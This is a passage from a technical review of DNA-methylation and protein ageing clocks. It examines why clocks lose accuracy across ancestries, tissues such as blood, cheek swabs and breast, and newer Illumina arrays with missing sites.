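Cruz-Gonzalez and colleagues point out that the clock did better on the Swedes even though they were older. This is a fair argument about the errors, because Horvath's clock tends to do worse in old age. It doesn't apply to the correlations, which depend on the spread of ages rather than the average. Half of the older Grady participants were between 55 and 58, whereas half of the older Swedes were 70 or above, so the Swedish correlation would probably have been higher even if the clock had been equally accurate in both groups.

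The three datasets also came from different laboratories and more than one type of chip. GENOA used the first EPIC chip, and the Swedish group published its data in 2013, before that chip existed. Differences between the ancestry groups could therefore come partly from differences between the studies. Error does vary between studies. Older African Americans in GENOA had a median error of 4.1 years, smaller than the 4.9 years for the whole White cohort in MAGENTA, including patients. GENOA's participants were younger, which may account for some of that. The replication makes it less likely that the MAGENTA result was a fluke, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to ancestry.

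### Telling Alzheimer's patients from controls

The team also compared age gaps in patients and controls, adjusting for estimated cell composition. On Horvath's clock, patients in the White cohort had slightly larger gaps than controls, with medians of 1.7 and 1.5 years (P = 0.041). The difference was not significant in any of the four admixed cohorts, and among Peruvians and Cubans the controls had the higher median.

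Other clocks gave less uniform results. PhenoAge separated patients from controls in African Americans (P = 0.008). DunedinPACE did so in African Americans (P = 0.0019), Puerto Ricans (P = 0.009) and White participants (P = 0.044), but not in Cubans or Peruvians. DunedinPACE was trained on people born in a single New Zealand city, and 17.9 per cent of its sites were missing from the MAGENTA data, so the software filled them in. Its strongest result still came from African Americans, so a clock trained on a narrow population can evidently be useful in other populations for some purposes.

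The reviewers doubted that the failures of Horvath's clock revealed anything about ancestry. One noted that an earlier study of more than 900 people had found a correlation of only about 0.07 between methylation age and cognitive function, so a null result in a small cohort is unsurprising. Another noted that even the result for White participants is not significant after correction for multiple testing. Six clocks in five cohorts make 30 comparisons, for which the strict Bonferroni threshold is 0.0017. None of the P values above meets it, though DunedinPACE in African Americans comes close.

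In reply, the team calculated each admixed cohort's power to detect a difference of 0.5 years, an effect size taken from earlier studies. Power ranged from 47 per cent for Cubans to 75 per cent for African Americans, which implies only about a 1 per cent chance of missing such an effect in all four cohorts. (The first version of the paper, *Methylation Clocks Do Not Predict Age or Alzheimer’s Disease Risk*, put the range at 26 to 84 per cent.) But the difference between medians in the White cohort was only 0.2 years. If the true effect were 0.2 years everywhere, a rough calculation from the same power figures suggests the chance of missing it in all four cohorts would be about 50 per cent.

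*Biological Age and Age Acceleration Predict Alzheimer's Disease Plasma Biomarker Levels* (2025) reports a positive result in a similar population. It describes clocks built from blood methylation in 704 older Hispanic adults, in whom age acceleration was associated with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's and with eight blood markers. The evidence that Horvath's clock predicts age less accurately in African Americans and Puerto Ricans is therefore stronger than the evidence that clocks generally fail to detect Alzheimer's in admixed people.

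### How a genetic variant can mislead a clock

A methylation quantitative trait locus, or meQTL, is a place in the genome where people carry different DNA letters and the difference is associated with the methylation level at some CpG site. The letter might, for example, change how strongly a protein binds nearby. The person's methylation at the site is then higher or lower for reasons unrelated to age.

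Suppose that each copy of a variant raises methylation by a, and that a fraction p of the chromosomes in a population carry it. Everyone has two copies of the chromosome, so the variant raises the average level by 2pa. If the two copies are independent, it also adds a variance of 2p(1 − p)a². For a clock with weight β at the site, moving to a new population changes the average clock age by

β × 2a × (p_new − p_train)

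and the variant adds scatter with a standard deviation of

β × a × √[2p(1 − p)]

One variant that Cruz-Gonzalez and colleagues examined has a frequency of 2 per cent in gnomAD, a large international database of human genomes, and 20 per cent among the African Americans in MAGENTA. Carriers had methylation about 0.04 higher at one of Horvath's sites. If the one-site clock, with its weight of 155.7 years, used such a site, its estimates for the African Americans would be 2.2 years too high on average. The scatter due to the variant would grow from 1.2 to 3.5 years. The offset would not affect the correlation, and the extra scatter would lower it only from 0.88 to 0.85 in a cohort with the same spread of ages as the training cohort.

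In a real clock, any one variant matters much less. Carriers of this one had a median error 0.4 years larger than other people. But variants at many sites can shift the predicted age in the same direction, and their frequencies tend to differ together between ancestries. In a cohort whose members range from almost no African ancestry to more than half, the combined offset would vary from person to person, adding scatter to the predictions. This might partly explain why predictions were so inaccurate for Puerto Ricans, although the team didn't test it directly.

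A variant can also destroy the CpG site itself by replacing its C or G, so that copy of the DNA can no longer be methylated there. On the one-site clock, a 50-year-old with one disrupted copy would have a reading of about 0.225 instead of 0.45 and would appear 35 years younger. Such variants exist at 245 of Horvath's 353 sites, but their average frequency is 0.01 per cent, and only one exceeds 1 per cent. The team also found very low frequencies in every ancestry group. They checked this because most people in gnomAD have European ancestry, so the overall average could hide variants common elsewhere. Disrupted sites could cause large errors in a few people's estimated ages, but they are too rare to explain a difference between cohorts.

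### How much do meQTLs explain?

Cruz-Gonzalez and colleagues collected genetic variants associated with DNA methylation (meQTLs) from three blood studies, covering Europeans, South Asians and African Americans. They found at least one such variant for 271 (77 per cent) of the 353 sites in Horvath's clock. The variants had a median frequency of 0.068 in people with African ancestry, against 0.004 to 0.046 in the eight other groups. In a separate comparison of 306 people of African ancestry and 300 of European ancestry, 84 of the clock's sites differed in methylation after adjustment for age and sex.

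The conditions for this mechanism exist, but there is less evidence that it causes the errors. Cruz-Gonzalez and colleagues found 56 sites in Horvath's clock where methylation was associated with larger errors in MAGENTA, and called it striking that 42 of them (75 per cent) had a meQTL. But 77 per cent of all the clock's sites have one, so 56 sites picked at random would include about 43. They also report that 56 of the 84 sites that differed between ancestries had a meQTL, which is 67 per cent and again no more than expected by chance.

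The comparison between clocks is also ambiguous. The team notes that Horvath's clock, which has the most meQTLs, lost the most accuracy, while DunedinPACE, which has none, was best at identifying Alzheimer's patients. But only 8 per cent of the sites in Hannum's clock and 1 per cent of those in Zhang's have a known meQTL, and both clocks were also least accurate in African Americans and Puerto Ricans. Something else must contribute, unless many relevant variants remain undiscovered, which is possible because the African American meQTL study had only 961 participants.

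A reviewer raised another problem with the frequencies. A study of African Americans can detect a variant only if enough participants carry it, so including that study tends to favour variants that are common in people with African ancestry. The team also did not remove duplicates from the list of 29,033 variants. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, and the average affected site had 108 of them, many presumably reflecting the same signal. This makes the extremely small P value for the frequency difference hard to interpret.

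Another reviewer asked whether people who carry more of these variants have larger errors, which would be the most direct test. The team found no clear relationship, either for all meQTLs or for those whose frequencies differ between ancestries, and revised its conclusion to say that meQTLs probably contribute but are not the only cause. Counting variants is a weak test because some raise the estimated age and others lower it. A better test would add up each person's variants, weighted by their effects and by the clock's weights, and compare the total with that person's signed error.

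Another way to find out why is to rebuild the clock. Cruz-Gonzalez and colleagues cite an age predictor that was designed to depend little on meQTLs and did well in African populations. They also suggest that PhenoAge may have worked in African Americans because its training data included them. But the American data supplied only the target that PhenoAge was trained to predict, and the weights on its methylation sites came from people in Italy.

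### Cells, surroundings and sample collection

The mixture of cell types in blood varies with both ancestry and age. The MAGENTA study had no cell counts, so for the Alzheimer's comparison it estimated the mixture from the methylation data, using a method that relies on reference samples and that nobody has evaluated extensively across populations. It did not adjust the correlations with calendar age for cell mixture, so differences in that mixture could account for part of the gap in accuracy.

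Environmental factors such as smoking, diet, infection and stress can also alter methylation, and the team had no comprehensive data on any of these. The team argues that genes are probably involved because accuracy fell in separate populations that share African ancestry. But these populations may also share exposures, including the poorer access to health care that the paper mentions. One reviewer warned against assuming that a correlation with genetic ancestry has a genetic cause, and the team agreed.

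If hardship does make some people age faster, a clock that captures this will have larger errors against calendar age in a cohort with more varied lives. Part of the error measured in the MAGENTA analysis would then be the signal that researchers hope to find in the age gap. Researchers may also make the opposite mistake, attributing a higher average age gap in African Americans to social conditions when some of it comes from a variant that was rare in the training data.

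Finally, the cohorts differed in how they were assembled. Five centres, in Miami, North Carolina, Ohio, Puerto Rico and Lima, collected and processed the blood. Randomising samples over chips protects against batch effects in measurement but not against differences in collection or storage. The team saw no grouping by centre in the two main directions of variation in the methylation data, but these account for less than a quarter of the variation. The cohort labels are also rough, because some participants described themselves as White while an administrator chose the label for others.

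| Possible cause | What the MAGENTA researchers did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted CpG sites | Checked frequencies by ancestry | Little; such variants are too rare |
| meQTLs | Mapped them to clock sites and compared frequencies | How much error they cause |
| Cell composition | Estimated it for the Alzheimer's analysis only | Its effect on age prediction |
| Environment | Had no comprehensive data on participants' exposures | Its whole contribution |
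| Laboratory and collection | Randomised samples over plates and chips | Collection centre, and all differences between the replication studies |

### Protein clocks that travelled well

Genetic distance doesn't always reduce a clock's accuracy much. The protein clock of Argentieri and colleagues, trained on 31,808 people in the UK Biobank, had almost the same correlation with calendar age in China (0.92) and Finland (0.94) as in Britain (0.94). The British participants were 93 per cent White, and the foreign test samples were 3,977 people from ten regions of China and 1,990 people in Finland. The cohorts also differed greatly in health. The Chinese sample deliberately included many people who later developed heart disease, and 36 per cent of its members died during follow-up, compared with 1 per cent of the mostly healthy Finns.

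The protein clock worked well in China, although the argument about meQTLs could have suggested otherwise, since genes influence protein levels as well as methylation. One possible reason is the size of its training set, which makes the weights less noisy and lets the model learn from a wide variety of people. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang's methylation clock also had a large training set, and although it was more accurate than Horvath's in every MAGENTA cohort, it was still least accurate in the same two cohorts.

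A wide range of ages raises a clock's correlation with age, which exaggerates the protein clock's advantage. Its correlation was 0.92 in the Chinese cohort, where ages ran from 30 to 78 with a standard deviation of 12 years. Other things being equal, that would fall to about 0.76 in a cohort with a standard deviation of 6. Across all ages, even Horvath's clock reached 0.85 and 0.88 in the African American replication cohorts. The protein clock still did better, but the difference was much smaller than that between 0.92 and 0.51.

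All three biobanks also used the same assay, Olink Explore 3072, which removes one large source of measurement shift, but sample handling before the assay varied. The Finnish team processed and froze its plasma within four hours, whereas half of the Chinese samples took more than ten hours to reach the centrifuge. To deal with the remaining differences, Argentieri and colleagues normalised the proteins separately in each cohort, rescaling every protein to run from 0 to 1 and then centring it on the cohort's median.

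This centring step removes any constant offset between cohorts, whether it comes from the laboratory, genes or age itself. It did no visible harm here because the cohorts' average ages were 57, 57 and 56. But if someone centred the readings of a cohort with an average age of 76 on the one-site clock's training average, the clock would return an average age of 50, which is 26 years too low. Without centring, it would be 5.8 years too low. The procedure also needs a whole cohort, so the reported accuracy doesn't carry over to a single patient's sample analysed on its own.

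Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations*, extended the approach to ten organs. They trained clocks on plasma proteins from 43,616 people in the UK Biobank and reported cross-cohort correlations of 0.98 for a Chinese sample and 0.93 for 800 people in the United States. These correlations would not show whether the clocks' estimates were too high or too low by a constant amount in one country.

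In *Proteomic organ-specific signatures, ageing traits, disease risks and genetic architecture*, Bennett, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained an overall clock and clocks for 18 organs in the China Kadoorie Biobank, and included a reverse test on about 50,000 people in the UK Biobank. This test helps check the role of sample size, because the training set had fewer than 2,800 people. Within the Chinese cohort, each additional year of kidney age gap was associated with a 19 per cent higher risk of chronic kidney disease, so the gaps were related to health there too. But Argentieri's group used the same cohort of 3,977 people, and Wang's paper has a Chinese sample of exactly that size and several of the same authors. The three papers are therefore best read as repeated use of one Chinese cohort, not as three independent confirmations.

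The Chinese and Finnish cohorts don't show whether the protein clock works in people with substantial African ancestry, the group in which the methylation clocks struggled. Horvath's methylation clock did as well in Peruvians as in White Americans, so success in other populations doesn't rule out a problem in this one. The UK Biobank sample did include 1,114 Black participants, and their protein age gaps had a similar distribution to everyone else's. This is evidence against a large offset, but these participants belonged to the cohort used to train the clock, and their samples went through the same assay programme. To find out whether protein clocks generalise better than methylation clocks, researchers would have to measure both proteins and methylation in the same people of varied ancestry. Argentieri and colleagues had no methylation data in any of their three cohorts, and the MAGENTA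 analysis tested only methylation clocks.

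## What happens when a clock trained on blood reads another tissue?

A clock can give the same person very different ages depending on which tissue the sample came from. Most clocks were trained on blood, but researchers and testing companies increasingly want to use saliva or cheek swabs, which people can collect at home.

### A sample is a mixture of cells

Almost all the cells in a body carry the same DNA sequence, but white blood cells and cells from the cheek lining use different genes, and their methylation differs at many sites whatever the person's age. Most samples also contain several cell types. The DNA in a blood sample comes from many kinds of white blood cell (leukocyte). A cheek (buccal) swab picks up epithelial cells from the cheek lining, along with some leukocytes. *Genome-wide analysis of DNA methylation in buccal cells* reports that the estimated epithelial share ranged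 from 57.6 to 96.7 per cent, and that this variation was the most important source of methylation differences between swabs.

Suppose that a share p of the DNA in a swab comes from epithelial cells and the rest from leukocytes. The methylation level at each site is then the average of the two cell types' levels, weighted by their shares. For any clock that is a weighted sum of levels, it follows that

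clock age = (1 − p) × A + p × B

where A is the clock age of the person's leukocytes on their own and B that of the epithelial cells. Say that a 50-year-old's leukocytes give 50 and the epithelial cells 80. A swab with 60 per cent epithelial cells gives 68, and one with 90 per cent gives 77. Both swabs could come from the same cheek on the same afternoon. A change in the mixture moves the clock age by the change in p times (B − A), here 0.3 × 30 = 9 years, without any change in the cells themselves.

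Clock ages also differ between cell types within blood. Jonkman, Dekkers and colleagues (2022), in *Functional genomics analysis identifies T and NK cell activation as a driver*, applied four clocks to purified immune cells. CD8 T cells, which kill infected cells, are called naive until they meet their target and effector cells once they are active. In a few donors, effector cells had clock ages 19 to 42 years higher than naive cells from the same person, depending on the clock. With a 40-year difference, replacing naive cells with effector cells in 5 per cent of a blood sample would raise the sample's clock age by two years.

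Naive cells become scarcer with age and activated ones more common, so a clock can predict age partly by detecting this change. In *Cell-type specific epigenetic clocks to quantify biological age at cell-type resolution*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2024) estimated how much it contributes. They trained one blood clock on ordinary data and another on data adjusted for the shares of 12 immune cell types, then tested both on 11 other blood datasets. The adjusted clock explained about 61 per cent as much of the variance in age as the unadjusted one, which leaves 39 per cent for the changing cell mixture. In the brain, the mixture accounted for 12 per cent. When the team stopped distinguishing naive cells from memory cells (those left over from past infections), the mixture seemed to account for only 16 per cent in blood, so most of its contribution comes from the shift between these two states.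 The 39 per cent may be somewhat too high, because in the team's simulations, adjusting for a cell type whose share changes with age also removed some of the ageing signal within that cell type.

Illness also changes the mix of cells in blood. Jonkman and colleagues point out that Alzheimer's disease, cardiovascular disease and cytomegalovirus infection all shift immune cells towards activated types, which could explain why patients have higher age gaps. Across 15 blood cohorts in *Variations in Innate Immune Cell Subtypes Correlate with Epigenetic Clocks*, people with a larger age gap on Horvath's clock had more memory CD8 cells and fewer naive CD4 cells. A blood age gap may therefore reflect the state of a person's immune system rather than how fast individual cells are ageing. A tissue with few immune cells has little of this immune signal for the clock to measure.

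### Five sample types from the same people

If cheek swabs from one cohort give higher ages than blood from another, the cause could be the tissue or the people. Sampling both tissues from each person separates these causes. Suppose a clock age is the sum of the person's calendar age, an effect specific to the person (genes, smoking, illness), an effect specific to the tissue, and noise. Subtracting a person's blood result from their cheek result cancels the first two terms. Averaging these differences across people estimates the difference between the tissue effects, although the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that always differs between the tissues, such as how the laboratory collects and stores them.

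*Cross‐tissue comparison of epigenetic aging clocks in humans* (Apsley, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared clock readings across tissues using 284 samples from 83 people aged 9 to 70. Both children and adults gave cheek swabs, saliva and dried blood spots. The 36 children also gave buffy coat, the layer of white cells in centrifuged blood, and the 47 adults gave blood mononuclear cells, a fraction that excludes granulocytes such as neutrophils. Of the 83 people, 43 gave all four sample types collected from their age group. The same technician ran every sample on the same type of array, so any clock sites missing from that array were missing for every tissue.

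| Clock | Tissues used in training | Cheek minus blood spots | Cheek minus buffy coat (children) | Cheek minus mononuclear cells (adults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath | Many, including cheek | −11.1 | −10.1 | −8.1 |
| Hannum | Blood | +26.2 | +29.3 | +28.3 |
| PhenoAge | Blood | +21.0 | +24.0 | +27.1 |
| GrimAge2 | Blood | +35.8 | +34.8 | +40.3 |
| Skin and Blood | Skin, blood, cheek | +1.3 | +0.8 | +2.0 |

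(Average within-person differences, in years. GrimAge2 is a later version of GrimAge.)

All three clocks trained only on blood gave much higher ages for cheek cells. DunedinPACE, also trained on blood, estimated a pace of aging of 1.61 for cheek cells and 0.96 for blood spots. The team had expected Horvath's clock to agree across tissues because it was trained on many of them, but its estimates were 8 to 11 years lower for cheek cells than for blood. Only the Skin and Blood clock, which Horvath and others published in 2018, came close to agreement.

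A difference between the estimates for two tissues doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Horvath's clock was on average 1.6 years too high for cheek cells and 10 to 13 years too high for the three types of blood sample. Hannum's clock was 11 years too high for cheek cells and 14 to 19 years too low for blood, even though it was trained on blood. Something other than tissue must have contributed to these errors. Comparing tissues within the same person removes that contribution if it is the same in both tissues.

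Researchers who study age gaps care less about the average offset than about whether people with high gaps in blood also have high gaps in cheek cells. Apsley and colleagues found that they mostly did not. Between different types of blood sample, the strongest correlation of age gaps was 0.74 for Horvath's clock, 0.75 for Hannum's and 0.86 for GrimAge2. Between oral and blood samples, the weakest correlations for the same clocks were 0.00, 0.05 and 0.03. Even the Skin and Blood clock, whose average ages agreed well, had a correlation of −0.11 between saliva and buffy coat. These are the extremes among many pairs of sample types, some with few people. The study also did not adjust the gaps for calendar age, and not adjusting can inflate such correlations. *Probing buccal-customized epigenetic clocks to investigate socioeconomic and health disparities* (Wu, Bosanac and colleagues, 2025) cites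 another study, of 21 people, that found somewhat better agreement between blood and cheek, with correlations of 0.25 for PhenoAge, 0.48 for GrimAge and 0.31 for DunedinPACE.

When Apsley and colleagues adjusted for batch and estimated cell proportions, the correlations fell by an average of 0.04, so the adjustment did not generally reveal a stronger relationship hidden by differences in cell mixture between people. A few correlations improved, including the Skin and Blood clock's correlation between saliva and buffy coat, which rose from −0.11 to 0.25. The adjustment was fairly crude for oral samples, because the method identified three unnamed cell types in cheek swabs and five in saliva without reference samples to check them against. It can account for one swab having more epithelial cells than another, but it cannot make epithelial cells comparable with leukocytes, and nearly all the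 DNA in a typical swab could still come from a cell type that is absent from blood.

### Four clocks in breast tissue

Garma, Pernas and colleagues (2026), in *A breast tissue-specific epigenetic clock provides accurate chronological age predictions*, tested four clocks on 553 samples of healthy breast tissue from seven studies, with donors aged 13 to 90. The clocks were Horvath, Hannum, PhenoAge and AltumAge, which is a neural network trained on many tissues. The team processed the raw data in two ways. Across all results, correlations with age ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 and RMSE from 8.5 to 22.7 years.

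As a baseline, the team used a model that ignores methylation and always predicts the donors' average age of 41. Its RMSE was 13.9 years, which is the standard deviation of their ages. The table shows the results with SeSAMe, one of the two processing methods.

| Model | Average error | SD of errors | RMSE | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltumAge | +5.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 0.87 |
| Hannum | −7.1 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 0.75 |
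| Horvath | +13.6 | 8.9 | 16.3 | 0.77 |
| PhenoAge | −16.0 | 12.9 | 20.5 | 0.54 |
| Always 41 | 0 | 13.9 | 13.9 | – |
| New breast clock | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.92 |

Horvath's clock and PhenoAge did worse than the baseline, but for different reasons. The squared RMSE is the squared average error plus the variance of the errors. For Horvath's clock, most of the squared RMSE comes from the average error, and subtracting 13.6 years from every estimate would leave an RMSE of 8.9. Removing PhenoAge's average error would leave an RMSE of 12.9, hardly better than guessing 41 for everyone. The paper's discussion attributes the worse-than-baseline results to the clocks trained on blood, but Hannum's blood clock beat the baseline and Horvath's multi-tissue clock did not. Horvath's training data did include normal breast tissue, though only 23 samples, so including a tissue in the training data evidently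 doesn't guarantee accuracy on it.

The new clock is an elastic net that uses methylation levels and their squares. To test it, Garma and colleagues trained it on six of the seven studies, predicted ages in the remaining one, and repeated this for each study. The RMSE was 5.6 years, about a third lower than AltumAge's. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team had already used all 553 samples to choose the candidate sites and the penalty strength. However, the clock also did well on 44 samples from a separate cancer project, with an RMSE of 5.1 or 6.3 years depending on the processing method.

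Those 44 samples were tumour-adjacent tissue, which looks normal under the microscope but comes from beside a tumour. In a larger set of such samples, the RMSE rose to about 8 years and the correlation fell to 0.81–0.82. On average, the clock underestimated age by 2.3 to 2.4 years in these samples and by 14 to 15 years in the tumours themselves. Garma and colleagues see this as a departure from normal ageing, and found that the clock's sites correlated much less with age in tumour-adjacent tissue than in healthy tissue (an average of 0.13 against 0.36 with one processing method).

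Some of this would have happened even if tumour-adjacent tissue aged normally. The team had picked the sites for their high correlations in the healthy samples, so correlations were likely to be lower elsewhere. The patients were also older, mostly between 40 and 80. With a correlation of 0.92, regression to the mean alone would make a 55-year-old look about two years too young. That is nearly the whole difference in tumour-adjacent tissue, but far too little to explain the result in tumours. Results from the older clocks are inconclusive. With AltumAge, the average gap was higher in tumour-adjacent than in healthy tissue under one processing method and lower under the other.

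### Clocks built for cheek cells

Retraining a clock on the new tissue removes much of the error. In *Epigenetic age predictions based on buccal swabs are more precise*, Eipel, Mayer and colleagues (2016) applied a three-site model they had trained on blood to 55 cheek swabs. Its estimates were 14.6 years too high on average, and the error was larger in swabs with more epithelial cells, as the mixture formula predicts. They then refitted the three weights to these swabs, which reduced the MAE to 4.3 years on the same swabs and 7.0 years on 55 others from different laboratories.

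Eipel and colleagues then added two sites where methylation differs sharply between epithelial cells and leukocytes but doesn't change with age in blood. In 11 swabs, methylation at these sites tracked the share of epithelial cells counted under a microscope (R² = 0.94). The five-site model had an MAE of 5.1 years in 26 of the validation swabs, significantly better than the three-site swab model. In another 37 people, all aged 18 to 35, it did no better than the three-site model (5.1 years against 4.8). They found that the adjustment mattered mainly in people over 35, because at younger ages the most informative site has similar methylation in both tissues.

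Two larger cheek clocks are PedBE, built from 1,032 people aged 0 to 20, and CheekAge. Shokhirev, Torosin and colleagues (2024), who all work for the New York company Tally Health, trained CheekAge on swabs from 8,045 adults. They selected models both for accuracy and for age gaps that correlated with answers about health and lifestyle. Its MAE was 3.5 years in 225 further swabs that the company had collected in the same way. In a small outside dataset, the MAE was 4.7 years for cheek cells and 7.8 for blood.

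Clocks trained on cheek cells can fail in blood, just as blood clocks fail in cheek cells. Among the children in the study by Apsley and colleagues, who were about 12 on average, PedBE overestimated age by one year in cheek cells and underestimated it by five years in blood. Matching the tissue isn't always enough. Wu and colleagues applied two cheek-cell clocks, CheekAge and PedBE, to cheek swabs from 1,058 people in Germany, aged 0 to 72. CheekAge's estimates correlated with calendar age at 0.96 but averaged 59.4, while the sample's average age was 42.4. PedBE's estimates averaged 30.2 and rose by only about half a year per calendar year, presumably because its training data stopped at age 20.

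Cheek clocks were no more closely related to health than blood clocks applied to the same swabs, although Wu and colleagues had expected them to be. After adjustment for age and sex, the association with self-rated poor health was 0.12 standard deviations for CheekAge and 0.08 for PedBE, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for three blood clocks. The blood clocks were also associated with income and education across the whole sample, whereas the cheek clocks were not. One blood clock, a version of PhenoAge, gave an average age of 99 years, but such an offset does not affect comparisons within one cohort. The training target may matter more than the tissue here, since PedBE, unlike the three blood clocks, was trained to predict calendar age.

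### Do tissues differ in true age?

When cheek cells get a higher clock age than blood from the same person, either the clock is miscalibrated for cheek cells or the cheek really is older. The second explanation is plausible because tissues differ in how often their cells divide and what they are exposed to. Apsley and colleagues cite other studies in which organs appear to age at different rates within one person. In an earlier study of the same participants, they found shorter telomeres, another marker associated with ageing, in cheek cells and saliva than in blood.

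The average differences look much more like miscalibration. Hannum's clock estimated cheek cells to be much older than blood, while Horvath's estimated them to be younger, and they can't both be right. The children's results are even harder to reconcile with faster ageing. A tissue that ages faster should pull further ahead every year, but the difference on Hannum's clock was 29 years in children of about 12 and 28 years in adults. A fixed difference in methylation between epithelial cells and leukocytes would produce this pattern. Gaps in the training data can also contribute to miscalibration. *Are objective measures of physical capability related to accelerated epigenetic age?* reports that Horvath's clock gave cheek cells from middle-aged British women an age 10.7 years too low, and suggests this was because the clock's training data had too few cheek samples from people of that age.

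The Skin and Blood clock's builders trained it to return calendar age in both blood and cheek cells. If cheek cells really were five years older, the fitting would have removed the difference, so the clock's near-agreement between the two tissues is not evidence that they are equally old. Garma and colleagues make this mistake when they conclude from their clock's average error of about zero that healthy breast tissue has no accelerated ageing, contrary to an earlier study.

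The low correlations between tissues are harder to interpret. They could mean that each tissue ages at its own pace, or that the clocks' errors in cheek cells are unrelated to their errors in blood. Measurement noise alone is a less likely explanation. Apsley and colleagues cite a study in which repeated measurements of cheek samples agreed at above 0.73. If age gaps were that reliable in both tissues, noise would reduce a perfect correlation to about 0.73, not to zero.

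Repeated samples of purified cells from the same people would be a better test. If the clock is equally sensitive to ageing in two cell types, a difference between their readings that stays constant for decades suggests a difference in calibration, while one that widens suggests that the cells age at different rates. Researchers could also check whether a tissue's age gap predicts disease in that organ better than the same person's blood age gap. Tong and colleagues took a step towards this with clocks for single cell types. Their liver-cell clock showed higher age gaps in several liver conditions, and their clocks for neurons and for glia, the brain's supporting cells, showed higher gaps in Alzheimer's disease, while ordinary clocks showed little or no difference. These results make it less likely that a changing cell mixture explains the gaps, but disease may alter methylation without ageing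 the cells. Comparing patients with controls also cannot establish whether one person's brain is older than their liver.

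## Why does a new measurement platform change the estimated age?

The same blood sample can give different clock ages when measured on different instruments. Manufacturers replace their instruments every few years, but a published clock's weights stay fixed, so a clock built on one platform soon has to run on data from another.

### Missing, shifted and noisier inputs

For a clock that is a weighted sum, a new platform changes a person's clock age by

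Σ_missing βⱼ(cⱼ − xⱼ) + Σ_measured βⱼδⱼ + Σ_measured βⱼeⱼ

The first sum runs over the sites that the new platform does not measure, where xⱼ is the old reading and cⱼ is the value the software substitutes for it. The other two sums run over the sites that both platforms measure. There, δⱼ is the average difference between the new and old readings at a site, and eⱼ is the remaining difference, which varies unpredictably from sample to sample.

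Suppose the new platform lacks the site used by the one-site clock. If the software fills in the training average of 0.45, everyone gets an age of 50. If it leaves the term out, which is the same as entering zero, everyone gets an age of −20. With hundreds of sites, the effect is usually smaller. Filling in averages then keeps the typical estimate about right but makes estimates rise less with age. For example, if the missing sites account for a tenth of the clock's rise with age, the estimate for someone 30 years older than the training average is three years lower.

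An offset of 0.02 at the site, as in the earlier example, adds 3.1 years to everyone's clock age. Extra noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 doesn't change the average estimate, but it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3.1 years, which raises the RMSE just as much. An analyst can correct for a known offset but not for the random noise in a single measurement.

### Why new chips lack old sites

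Illumina released its 27K chip in 2008, the 450K in 2011, the first EPIC chip (EPICv1) in 2016 and the second (EPICv2) in 2023. The number of sites grew from about 27,000 to over 900,000, but each new chip also dropped some of the earlier sites. *Critical evaluation of the Illumina MethylationEPIC BeadChip microarray* reports that the 450K and EPICv1 share 450,161 probes. *Technical variability across the 450K, EPICv1, and EPICv2 DNA methylation arrays* (Lussier, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 369,639 sites are on all three of the latest chips.

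Illumina left about 143,000 EPICv1 probes out of EPICv2 because they performed poorly, and genetic variants probably distort the readings of about 73 per cent of them. But clocks trained on the older chips give weight to some of these sites. *Accounting for differences between Infinium MethylationEPIC v2 and v1* (Zhuang, Jude and colleagues, 2025) counts the sites that each clock has lost, and also covers another Illumina product, the Methylation Screening Array.

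| Clock | Sites used | Missing on EPICv1 | Missing on EPICv2 | Missing on Screening Array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath | 353 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| Hannum | 71 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Skin and Blood | 391 | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| PhenoAge | 513 | 0 | 18 | 3 |
| DunedinPACE | 173 | 0 | 29 | 2 |
| Principal-component clocks | 78,464 | 0 | 5,801 | 51,108 |

The same concern arose before EPICv2. *Systematic evaluation of DNA methylation age estimation with common preprocessing methods* describes it for Horvath's and Hannum's clocks when EPICv1 replaced the 450K. The missing sites differ between arrays, and only three of Horvath's are missing from both EPIC versions. The losses also vary by clock. For example, the Screening Array has nearly all of DunedinPACE's sites but lacks almost two thirds of those that the principal-component clocks need.

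### Deleting sites from old data

To isolate the effect of the missing sites, Garma and Quintela-Fandino (2024) ran four clocks twice on existing blood data from 10,835 people, once with all the clocks' sites and once with only those on EPICv2 (*Applicability of epigenetic age models to next-generation methylation arrays*). The remaining sites had identical readings in both runs, so neither an offset nor noise could contribute to the difference. The fourth clock, cAge, is a more recent predictor of calendar age with 4,058 parameters.

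| Clock | r, all sites | r, EPICv2 sites only | Average age gap, all sites | Average age gap, EPICv2 sites only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannum | 0.92 | 0.93 | +6.4 | −19.1 |
| Horvath | 0.90 | 0.90 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| PhenoAge | 0.91 | 0.91 | −5.3 | −4.1 |
| cAge | 0.98 | 0.98 | +1.1 | +2.7 |

(Age gaps in years, without adjustment for calendar age.)

Hannum's clock became 25 years too young relative to its own earlier estimates, yet its correlation with calendar age rose slightly.

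The size of that shift depends on how the software handles missing sites. If it had filled in the dataset's own average at each one, the average estimate from Hannum's clock would not have changed. The missing terms must therefore have added little or nothing to the sum, although together they normally add about 25 years to a typical person's estimate. The shift also depends on how many sites are missing. Garma and Quintela-Fandino kept 84.5 per cent of Hannum's sites, and so removed 11, whereas Zhuang and colleagues list seven as missing from EPICv2. The counts may differ because 11 sites are missing from at least one of the two EPIC versions.

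Garma and Quintela-Fandino then trained a new clock using only sites present on the 450K and both EPIC chips. They started from 10,000 sites with a linear relation to age, added the squared levels of 300 sites with a curved relation, and fitted an elastic net to data from 7,259 people. In 2,095 people from six other studies, the median absolute error was 2.1 years. A refined version first estimates a person's age and then applies a model for that age group, which reduced the error to 1.7 years. On the same people, the full cAge clock had an error of 1.9 years, which rose to 2.2 years without the missing sites. A clock can evidently predict calendar age from blood without the sites that Illumina removed, but the remaining sites may still give different measurements on different chips.

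### The same blood on two chips

Testing the platform's effect on estimated age requires measuring the same samples on both platforms. Zhuang and colleagues ran blood DNA from 67 adults on both EPICv1 and EPICv2. The participants came from studies in Vietnam, the Philippines, the United States and Germany, with average ages from 37 to 75. Each person's two measurements used DNA from the same aliquot, so the person's biology and cell mixture were the same in both.

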